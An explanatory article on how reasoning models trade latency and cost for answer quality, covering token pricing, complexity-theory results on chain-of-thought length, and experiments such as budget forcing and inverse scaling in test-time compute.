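# How reasoning models trade speed for answer quality

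## What a reasoning model spends and what it gets

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long stretch of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers train these models mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the habits that led to correct answers are strengthened. Writing the intermediate text takes time and costs money, but it improves the answers to many hard problems. OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. As of late 2026, the leading developers all sell reasoning models, usually with a setting for how long the model reasons.

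### One token at a time

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. To write, a model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation to produce the next. Reading is much faster because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start and the hardware can process them in parallel, whereas the model can't generate a new token until it has picked the one before it.

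A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each new token, however hard the question is. If it answers at once, it can therefore do very little computation before its answer begins. A chain of thought lets it do more, because it can write down intermediate results and use them in every later step. Users of ordinary models had already found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt often improved the answer. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, described o1 as the full realisation of this technique, since OpenAI applied it in training as well as in use.

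Training changed what the text contained. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, the model came to correct its own mistakes, to break tricky steps into simpler ones and to try another approach when the current one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. (OpenAI chose to show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so most of what a customer pays for in a hard query is text the customer never sees.)

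### What the thinking costs

Two formulas cover most of the accounting. The first gives latency, the time from putting a question to receiving the finished answer:

latency ≈ time to first token + (tokens written ÷ generation speed)

Generation speed here means tokens per second in a single chain for a single user. The second formula gives the bill:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

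Thinking tokens count as output in both.

If a model writes 40,000 thinking tokens, or some 30,000 words, on a hard question, the thinking takes about 11 minutes at 60 tokens per second and 53 seconds at 750. The 60 is a slightly generous round number for a flagship model at standard speed. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra*, a listing by a company that routes requests to AI models, gives that model's speed as 47 tokens per second, at which the same thinking would take 14 minutes. The listing also gives a delay of 3.4 seconds before the first token, which hardly matters at this length. The 750 is the top speed in OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which introduced a special service tier for the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

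Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, 40,000 output tokens cost $1.60, and a 1,000-token question adds less than a cent. The cost formula doesn't include speed, so at a single list price the 11-minute chain and the 53-second chain cost the same. In practice, developers charge extra for speed. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, sets the Ultrafast rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard rate through February 2027 and six times after that, which brings the price of these 40,000 tokens to $4.80 and then $9.60.

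Both formulas describe a single response, and a response has a maximum length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a limit of 128,000 output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. At 47 tokens per second and GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million tokens, the longest possible response takes about 45 minutes and costs $6.40. Jobs that run for hours or days consist of many responses. They also include time the latency formula leaves out, such as waiting for a program to run or a search engine to return results.

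### Serial and parallel compute

All of this computation is inference-time compute, which the developer or the customer uses to answer one question, whereas training compute is used to make the model. More inference-time compute can be added in serial or in parallel. Serial compute consists of steps that depend on each other's results, and a single chain of thought is entirely serial. Parallel compute consists of separate attempts that run at the same time. Making a cake, for example, is serial, because it has to be mixed before it is baked and baked before it is iced. Ten bakers with ten ovens can make ten cakes in an hour, but making one cake in six minutes would take a faster baker and a faster oven.

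*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives another everyday example, finding a fact on the internet. A person who works at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one would, depending on how much their luck and skill vary.

Parallel attempts also require a way to choose among the results. The o1 announcement reports that one attempt per AIME problem scored 74%, while taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%. Using a separately trained scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. If each attempt were the 40,000-token chain from the example above, the bill per problem would rise from $1.60 to about $102 for 64 attempts and $1,600 for 1,000, while the wait would stay near 11 minutes if enough machines were free. Voting helped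 much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, where 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one but individual attempts often miss it, and it can't correct a mistake that most attempts share.

The same announcement also describes a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further in programming and tested on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours to solve six problems, with at most 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and used test cases and a learned scoring function to pick 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. Picking at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above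 the gold medal threshold, without any selection strategy, because the contest's grader in effect did the selecting. Most real questions don't come with such a grader, so the 362 measures what the model could sometimes produce more than what it could reliably deliver.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Chapter 3 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways an intelligence could far exceed the human one. It could think faster, combine many minds, or think better.

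A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, so it might do best at work inside computers, where it wouldn't have to wait for physical things to move.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one. Companies and academic fields are modest examples of collective intelligence. A collective improves when it gains members or is better organised, and it does best on work that can be split into parts and done at the same time.

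A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to the gap between humans and other animals. It can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, but it need not do ordinary human tasks any faster. Bostrom adds that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so they differ mainly in what each is good at directly.

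### How thinking time became something to buy

The idea of trading training compute for inference-time compute predates reasoning models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, traces part of the history through AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. Without looking ahead, its neural network estimated which moves a skilled player might choose and who was likely to win. A search procedure then called the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The network played better with search than alone, but each move took far more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would have chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network.

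For the exchange rate, the essay draws on work by Jones in 2021 and by Villalobos and Atkinson in 2023. Ten times more computation on the task at hand often helped about as much as three to ten times more computation in pre-training, the initial and usually largest phase of training. Forethought turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

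An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so by this rule, thinking a hundred times longer (two orders of magnitude) is equivalent to about 25 times more pre-training (1.4 orders of magnitude). The rule is rough and only holds while the model can use the extra computation. Many older techniques reached a plateau where more computation didn't help. The essay also predicts uneven gains, with the largest on problems whose solutions can be checked objectively and on problems that take humans a long time. Results in the o1 announcement fit this prediction. Human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some language tasks.

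A pair of charts made o1 influential. Both plotted the model's accuracy on AIME problems with a single attempt. Accuracy rose with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the compute the finished model used for thinking in the other. The horizontal axis was logarithmic in both, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out, a steady climb on such a chart means that compute rises exponentially for gains that rise only linearly, even though it looks like healthy progress.

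Suppose a model scores 40% with the 40,000-token chain, and each tenfold increase in thinking adds 20 points. Reaching 60% then costs $16 and takes nearly two hours per question at 60 tokens per second, while reaching 80% costs $160 and takes more than 18 hours. The gains must eventually shrink, since no score can exceed 100%. Whether the higher score is worth the money and time depends on the question. Few people would pay $160 for a recipe, but it would be a trivial sum for the solution to an important research problem.

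Developers now let customers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, since customers differ in what an answer is worth to them. GPT-6 Astra has five settings: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter report, also lists five levels for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, users can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, but they can in some of the smaller models in the family. For one of those smaller models, the guide recommends starting at medium and going higher if the gain in quality "is worth the added time and tokens". Companies now also specify effort when they report results. In Anthropic's comparison of Claude Fable 5.2 with its rivals, each model runs at its highest available effort unless a label gives another setting.

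The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking each to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing as 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max, or roughly 2,900, 4,400 and 22,000 tokens at $40 per million. All three drawings are recognisable. The one at max has layered feathers and a trailing red scarf, and cost nearly eight times as much as the one at high. The older GPT-6 Astra used more tokens than its successor at high and xhigh but only about 12,600 at max, so the same setting can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Each figure comes from a single drawing, and a second try might well have used a different number of tokens.

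Customers can now pay separately for longer thinking and faster thinking, and can combine them. The earlier question that takes 11 minutes at 60 tokens per second would take 53 seconds at 750. Alternatively, the customer could wait the same 11 minutes and get 500,000 tokens of thinking, spread over several responses, at a standard price of $20. That is 12.5 times as much thinking, or slightly more than one tenfold step along the o1 curve. The first choice is an advantage in speed in Bostrom's sense. The second gives up the speed in the hope of a better answer. How much better the answer is depends on the problem, the model and whether one long chain does something that many short ones cannot.

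## Theory: what longer chains of steps make computable

Whether one long chain can do something that many short ones cannot is partly a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs. Researchers have recently used this theory to work out which problems a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all language models, can solve with a given number of written steps. Their theorems support the idea that some problems need long chains, though several rest on unproven conjectures.

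### One pass through the layers

A transformer is a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model runs the text through the whole stack once, which is called a forward pass. In each layer, the model does a small calculation for every position in the text at the same time, using the previous layer's output at earlier positions. Layer 6 is the first layer that can use a result from layer 5, so if each step of a calculation depends on the previous one, a model with 50 layers can do only a limited number of steps in one pass.

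A longer text gives each layer more positions to process in parallel but adds no layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as more width without more depth, and points out that filler has the same effect. Writing a row of dots before the answer gives a model more positions to compute in, but the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer.

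A meaningful token can carry an intermediate result from one pass through the model to the next. The model computes the token at its last layer and feeds it back in at the first layer on the next pass, so every layer can work on it again. A 50-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run a calculation through up to 50,000 layers in sequence instead of 50.

### TC0, NC1 and P

Theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it, which is also the number of rounds it needs if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready. Its size is the number of gates, and that size is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

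TC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input gets. Their gates may read any number of bits and include AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count, add long lists of numbers and multiply. In NC1, each gate reads at most two bits, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of layers. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, each of which may depend on the one before.

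TC0 lies inside NC1, which lies inside P, and most theorists believe that each larger class contains problems the smaller one lacks. A single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from this result. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside the same class.

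### Rearranging five books

Five books, A to E, stand in order on a shelf. An instruction to rearrange them lists, for each place from first to last, the current position of the book that should go there, so 2 3 4 5 1 changes ABCDE to BCDEA. The task is to read a long list of these instructions, which mathematicians call permutations, and give the final order.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
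| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | A C D E B |
| 3 2 1 4 5 | D C A E B |
| 1 2 3 5 4 | D C A B E |

Swapping the first two instructions would give C B D E A after two steps instead of A C D E B. A model therefore can't solve the task by counting how often each instruction appears.

With a chain of thought, the model writes down the order of the books after each instruction, as in the right-hand column. Each pass then only has to read the latest order, find the next instruction and combine the two. Five books have 120 possible orders, and there are 120 possible instructions, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every combination, however long the list of instructions is.

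A model that answers immediately has to combine the entire list within its layers. It could merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, since two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one. A list of 1,024 instructions becomes 512 after one round, then 256, and after ten rounds only one is left. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this task is as hard as any problem in NC1, because shallow circuits can translate every NC1 problem into a list of permutations of five objects. If one pass could handle lists of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

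In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. To test whether a chain helped only by giving the model more to learn from, the researchers also trained models to predict the partial results without writing them down and reading them back. Those models did worse than models with a chain, especially when they had few layers.

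He and colleagues used only the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce. Without a chain, two-layer models kept track of the running result for about 8 items, four-layer models for about 30 and eight-layer models for about 110. With a chain, four-layer models were right every time at every length tested, up to 128. The researchers also tested adding up positions on a 60-step dial, where the order of the items makes no difference, and models without a chain solved that at full length.

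### What each length of chain allows

Merrill and Sabharwal studied how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write. A logarithmic number, about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens, adds little. If standard conjectures hold, the model still can't always determine whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two places. With a linear number, roughly one step per input token, it can simulate any finite-state machine. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, one of a fixed set. The bookshelf is a finite-state machine with 120 states. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

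These results follow from a general relation. Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps, and TIME(t) for those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t steps. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right-hand side,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a single token can record one of its steps: the symbol it wrote, the direction it moved and the state it entered. To find out what the tape now holds at the machine's position, a later pass adds up the moves to locate that position and looks back for the last token that wrote there. This gives the left half. The right half holds because each new token looks back over all the earlier text, so imitating a chain of t steps takes an ordinary computer roughly t² + n² operations.

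The constructions assume a somewhat idealised model, whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. Each attention head, the component that draws on earlier text, must average equally over its best matches and ignore everything else. It must also use only positions before its own. Merrill and Sabharwal slightly generalise the normalisation step inside each layer as well. Of these conditions, their upper limits on what a chain can achieve depend only on the precision.

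Li and colleagues prove a similar result for models with fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. A chain of T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, with each token giving one gate's output. To produce each token, the model looks up the two values that feed into the next gate and computes the result. The position encoding, which marks where each token stands, also stores the circuit's wiring, so every input length may need a different model. Without a chain, a fixed-precision model is limited to AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. AC0 circuits provably can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, so a chain gives these models a proven advantage.

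Li and colleagues also explain why a very short chain doesn't help here. If each token has two possible values, a chain of ten tokens has 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Parallel hardware can replace a chain of logarithmic length this way, but a chain of 1,000 tokens has about 10³⁰¹ versions, too many for any hardware to try.

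### How short a chain can be

Even when a linear chain is enough for a task, a shorter one might also work. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) began the systematic study of minimum chain lengths, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises the known bounds. Multiplying, finding a median and telling whether the number of 1s is odd need at least a linear number of steps. Finding a route through a directed graph without loops needs on the order of E log V steps, where E is the number of connections and V is the number of nodes. For 5,000 connections and 1,000 nodes, that is around 50,000 steps, up to a constant factor.

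These bounds apply to models in which each attention head attends to exactly one position, whereas real models spread their attention. Multiplication is in TC0, so in principle a real model might not need a chain for it. But according to Amiri and colleagues, experiments suggest that transformers often need a chain even for problems in TC0.

He and colleagues ask what an already trained model can do without the content of its chain. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on it. Replacing the finished chain with filler leaves the model only a fixed number of passes, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. A shallow process can't write a working substitute for the chain either, which rules out compressing this kind of reasoning into a few tokens. For the 60 permutations, the ceiling is one in 60, the same as guessing, provided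 that TC0 and NC1 differ. When the researchers replaced the chains of their small models, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

A result from November 2026 needs no conjecture at all. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for any reasonable chain length r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

where ⊊ means that the right-hand side contains everything on the left and more. For instance, some problems are solvable with n^1.01 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n.

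The proof builds on the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which established that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Since Turing machines and transformers can simulate each other, a big enough increase in chain length, from t to t⁹, must also let transformers solve more problems. Le and colleagues pad inputs with meaningless symbols to show that if some slight increase added no solvable problems, the next slight increase would add none either, and so on up to t⁹, which would contradict the earlier result. The argument guarantees that some problems need the extra steps, but it doesn't identify a natural one.

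### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that progress on many important problems in reasoning, decision making and the modelling of changing systems requires more serial compute, because more parallel compute isn't enough. They use Sudoku as an example. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the easy ones, because the blanks in the hard puzzle depend on each other.

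Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size can solve it at a depth that grows no faster than some power of log n, and inherently serial otherwise. By this definition the bookshelf task is parallel, because merging steps in pairs cuts 1,024 steps to ten rounds. Li and colleagues nevertheless call it inherently serial. A single pass of a transformer can't handle ever longer lists, but a large enough parallel machine could.

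Their better examples are problems with no known shortcut of this kind. In Rule 110, a row of cells switches on and off according to eight rules about neighbouring cells. The system can simulate any computer, and no one knows how to find a distant row without working through most of the rows before it. Colliding billiard balls can also simulate a computer, so predicting them exactly is just as hard. These problems are P-complete, meaning that a fast parallel method for one would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. One could use parallel hardware to guess a system's entire history and check every step at once, but the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the history. With two options per step, there are about 10³⁰ possible histories of 100 steps.

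The argument is weaker for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues note that a grade-school word problem is a graph of small calculations, and that evaluating such graphs in general is P-complete. But most grade-school problems take only a few steps, and extending the argument to olympiad problems is an extrapolation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case. A parallel method may handle most practical cases, or give a good enough approximate answer.

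### Are the conjectures still open?

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so a conjecture from a 2023 paper may since have been proved or disproved. The separation of TC0 from NC1 still appears to be unproved in early December. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model as of 7 October, lists a proof that randomness doesn't help computers with very little memory, but no title about separating TC0 from NC1. The most recent entries in *All reports in year 2026* (2026), a list from the online complexity theory archive ECCC, go up to 21 November and don't include such a proof either.

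In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls this the most important complexity result of the year so far, but says it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). On 3 December, he still saw no good approach to P versus NP (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Aaronson declined to guess whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come within days or take more than a year (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

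Conjectures can also turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Many results relied on it until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October. In response, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. The theorems about chains of thought don't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, a single pass might be able to rearrange the books, but the hierarchy of Le and colleagues and the match between polynomial chains and P would both still hold.

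### From possible procedures to real models

Even if every conjecture were proved, a theorem that some transformer can solve a problem doesn't show that training will produce that transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal make this caveat themselves, and the experiments by He and colleagues support it. Models without a chain reached only 25% on another puzzle with 60 elements, although a shallow circuit can solve it completely. When the researchers trained models to write down the running result only after every few items, accuracy stayed at chance, although one pass can combine a few items because that takes a fixed amount of work. Even with its full chain, Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, got 62% right with four permutations described in words and 29% with eight. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) offers a proof that training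 can succeed, but in a setting much simpler than the training of a commercial model.

The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Merging 1,024 instructions takes ten rounds, so a 50-layer model may well have enough depth to do it in one pass. If it fails, the more likely explanation is that it never learned the method during training.

It is also unclear how many hard problems have this serial structure. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group. Computers could check the groups in parallel, but there are far too many groups to check. Liu and colleagues concede that for problems like this, the amount of computation matters more than whether it is serial. Searching for a mathematical proof resembles both kinds of problem, since there are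 many approaches to try and each may take a long series of dependent steps.

A chain of polynomial length can still be too slow or expensive to be practical. The table shows how long chains of different lengths would take and what they would cost for an input of 1,000 tokens, at 60 tokens per second and $40 per million tokens. These estimates leave out rereading earlier text.

| Steps | Tokens written | Time | Cost |
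|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 10 | 0.2 seconds | under a cent |
| n | 1,000 | 17 seconds | 4 cents |
| n² | 1 million | 4.6 hours | $40 |
| n³ | 1 billion | 193 days | $40,000 |

Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes will usually be impractical. Imitating a Turing machine one token at a time is also inefficient. A model that can run code could write a short program to rearrange the books, and an ordinary processor would execute a million instructions in well under a second.

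## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

Researchers can also test directly how extra reasoning steps affect a trained model's accuracy. They ask the model the same questions several times, keeping its weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed and changing only the length of its chain of thought, so any change in accuracy is caused by the change in length.

It is hard to control how long a model thinks, because asking for a particular length doesn't work well. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote token limits into the prompt, but their model couldn't reliably count its own tokens. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model took fewer, longer steps and wrote about as much as before. They had more success with a method they call budget forcing, in which they intervened in the text while the model was writing it.

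### Budget forcing

A reasoning model ends its thinking by writing a special marker, and then writes its answer. Budget forcing overrides that marker in one of two ways:

- To shorten the chain, the experimenter's software counts the thinking tokens. When the count reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker itself, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.
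- To lengthen the chain, the software blocks the marker when the model is about to write it and adds the word "Wait" instead. The model continues from there, often by checking its work. The software can do this several times in a row.

In one example, a model had to count the times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It counted two and was about to finish. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the question, went through the letters again and answered three.

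Muennighoff and colleagues made their test model, s1-32B, by training an ordinary open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. On the 30 problems from the two 2024 AIME exams, s1-32B scored 50.0% when its thinking length was not controlled. Budget forcing raised the score to 56.7%, with an average of about 7,300 thinking tokens. Accuracy had leveled off by the time the software had blocked the end-of-thinking marker six times.

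Those 6.7 points amount to two exam problems. The evidence for choosing the word "Wait" is even weaker. After two blocks, "Wait" gave one more correct AIME answer than "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word at all. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the score with "Wait" stayed at 93.0%. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a forced extension can help, but weak evidence of how much.

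### A logarithmic curve that levels off

Over the range from very short to long chains, accuracy usually follows the shape of OpenAI's o1 chart. It rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, then levels off. The rising part is approximately

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

where a sets the starting level and b is the number of points gained per doubling. Suppose b is 5. Ten times more thinking is 3.32 doublings, since 2^3.32 ≈ 10, so it adds about 17 points. A model that scores 40% with 4,000 tokens would score about 57% with 40,000, for ten times the wait. Each additional point requires about 15% more tokens than the total so far.

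Such a curve can arise when the problems in a benchmark need very different amounts of thinking. If those amounts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the limit lets the model finish the same number of additional problems. The curve levels off once the limit exceeds what the model would write without one.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes the s1-style budget-forcing curve mainly, and perhaps entirely, to the forced maximum length, which cuts the model off early. *Budget Internalization* (2026) produces a similar curve for an ordinary model by calculating accuracy at each budget from saved responses. It counts a response only if it is correct and finished within the budget, so the curve can rise without the model thinking any longer. Such a curve shows that the model needs the tokens it normally writes, but it doesn't show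 whether more tokens would help.

The same work tests the second question on a small 2026 model, Qwen3.5-4B, after training with a budget of 4,000 tokens. The experimenters took a finished response, removed the answer and the end-of-thinking marker, added "Wait" and had the model continue. The model used more tokens, but its accuracy didn't start rising again.

### Why extra thoughts stop helping

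Muennighoff and colleagues found two limits to making a model think longer. Models prevented from stopping sometimes repeat themselves in a loop. They also run out of context window, the maximum amount of text a model can work with at once. When the researchers told s1-32B to use up to 512 steps, its response exceeded the window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and accuracy fell sharply.

*Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested budget forcing with many more rounds. It used two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each model had to continue up to 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 50 or 100 times, or until it had written about 32,000 tokens. Both did best with two extra rounds, which raised their average accuracy by 7% and 9% in relative terms (a score of 50% would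 become 53.5% or 54.5%). Accuracy declined with more rounds.

Metel and colleagues suspected that the accumulated text was part of the problem. Incorrect solutions tend to be longer than correct ones, because a model that starts badly spends many tokens trying to recover, and its later thoughts build on that muddled text. Their method, Min-Seek, lets the model look back only at the question, its first attempt and the shortest of its later thoughts. With Min-Seek, the smaller model settled at about 14% above its ordinary score from 100 rounds onwards, and the larger one at about 10%. The old text therefore causes at least part of the usual decline, and managing that text better can prevent it. However, the improvement still levelled off. The researchers also ran each question only once per setting, on models far smaller than commercial ones.

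A model can also get stuck on an answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) studied three methods that produce a complete answer and then improve it over many rounds. In the first, the model summarises its last answer and tries again from the summary. In the second, it criticises the answer and revises it. The third keeps 12 answers at a time and writes new ones from random selections of the old ones. Each method was tested with three models on three benchmarks of mathematics and games, making 27 combinations.

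Rance and colleagues grouped answers with similar meanings and looked for attractors, sets of answers that the process rarely leaves once it enters them. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds, ranging from 23.3% to 88.7% across the combinations. An attractor is harmless if the answer in it is right. To find avoidable failures, the researchers compared pairs of stuck runs that used the same method, model and question. In 15.4% of pairs, one run was stuck among only wrong answers, while the other had found a correct one. From this they estimate that escaping bad attractors would add at least 5.8 points of accuracy.

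Rance and colleagues tried to reduce early trapping by picking one of three models at random for each call, since an answer that traps one model may not trap another. Early trapping fell by 21.2 points on average. But mixing models also led the process away from correct answers, so final accuracy improved only under a schedule that balanced mixing against using the strongest model alone. That schedule raised accuracy by 2.2 points on olympiad questions and 2.3 on games. They didn't test any frontier models.

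### Revision and effort settings

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent, low-cost reasoning models on a wider range of work, with 350 tasks in mathematics, programming, workflows across simulated apps, and work in a computer terminal. Most of their comparisons involve several attempts at once, but two of the models also had enough context to revise their own work. In mathematics and programming, these two models answered, criticised their answer and rewrote it if they found a fault. In the other two areas, they worked as agents, taking actions one after another and reviewing their progress every two steps. The total limit was four times that of a single answer.

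| Tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: once | With revision | Qwen3-Next-80B: once | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 46 | 48 | 31 | 30 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 98 | 76 | 76 |
| App workflows (160) | 78 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal (30) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flash's workflow result is the only large change. With revision, Flash gained 11 tasks and lost 34, which is unlikely to be chance even after correcting for the study's many comparisons. Actions in these apps persist, so bad advice halfway through a task may do damage that later thinking can't undo.

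Yang and colleagues give a simple formula for when revision pays in the other two areas. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × d

which is positive only if p is below r ÷ (r + d). If revision corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones, it helps a model that starts below 83% and harms one that starts above. Flash began the programming tasks with one wrong answer to correct and 99 right ones to spoil. It lost one of them when its criticism ran past the limit and it ended up submitting nothing.

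These results probably come from the range where more thinking improves answers very little. A single answer in mathematics or programming could already use up to 131,072 tokens, so the baseline had ample room to think. Revision could also stop early, and in those two areas it used only 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as answering once, well under the fourfold limit.

Customers more often lengthen the thinking by turning up the effort setting. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison by Kapoor and colleagues, who tested models working as agents. Higher effort improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, and gave equal or lower accuracy in the other 21. Because the 21 include ties, the count doesn't establish that higher effort usually does harm, but a customer who always chose the highest setting would gain no accuracy more often than not.

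### Tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer thinking makes answers worse. Standard arithmetic benchmarks didn't show the effect, so they built their own tasks. One type begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have, to which the answer is always two.

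The experiments varied thinking length in two ways. In the controlled version, the researchers requested a particular budget or effort level. In the natural version, they let the model decide how long to think, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

When the question included irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its chains of thought got longer, in both versions of the experiment. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the natural version. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy improved with a larger reasoning budget when the distraction was code. The models' chains of thought often included the simple answer as a possibility and then returned to the distractions.

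Models also made mistakes on questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models treated this as the birthday paradox and started calculating. Adding irrelevant material to these questions tended to raise accuracy, apparently because it made the paradox harder to recognise.

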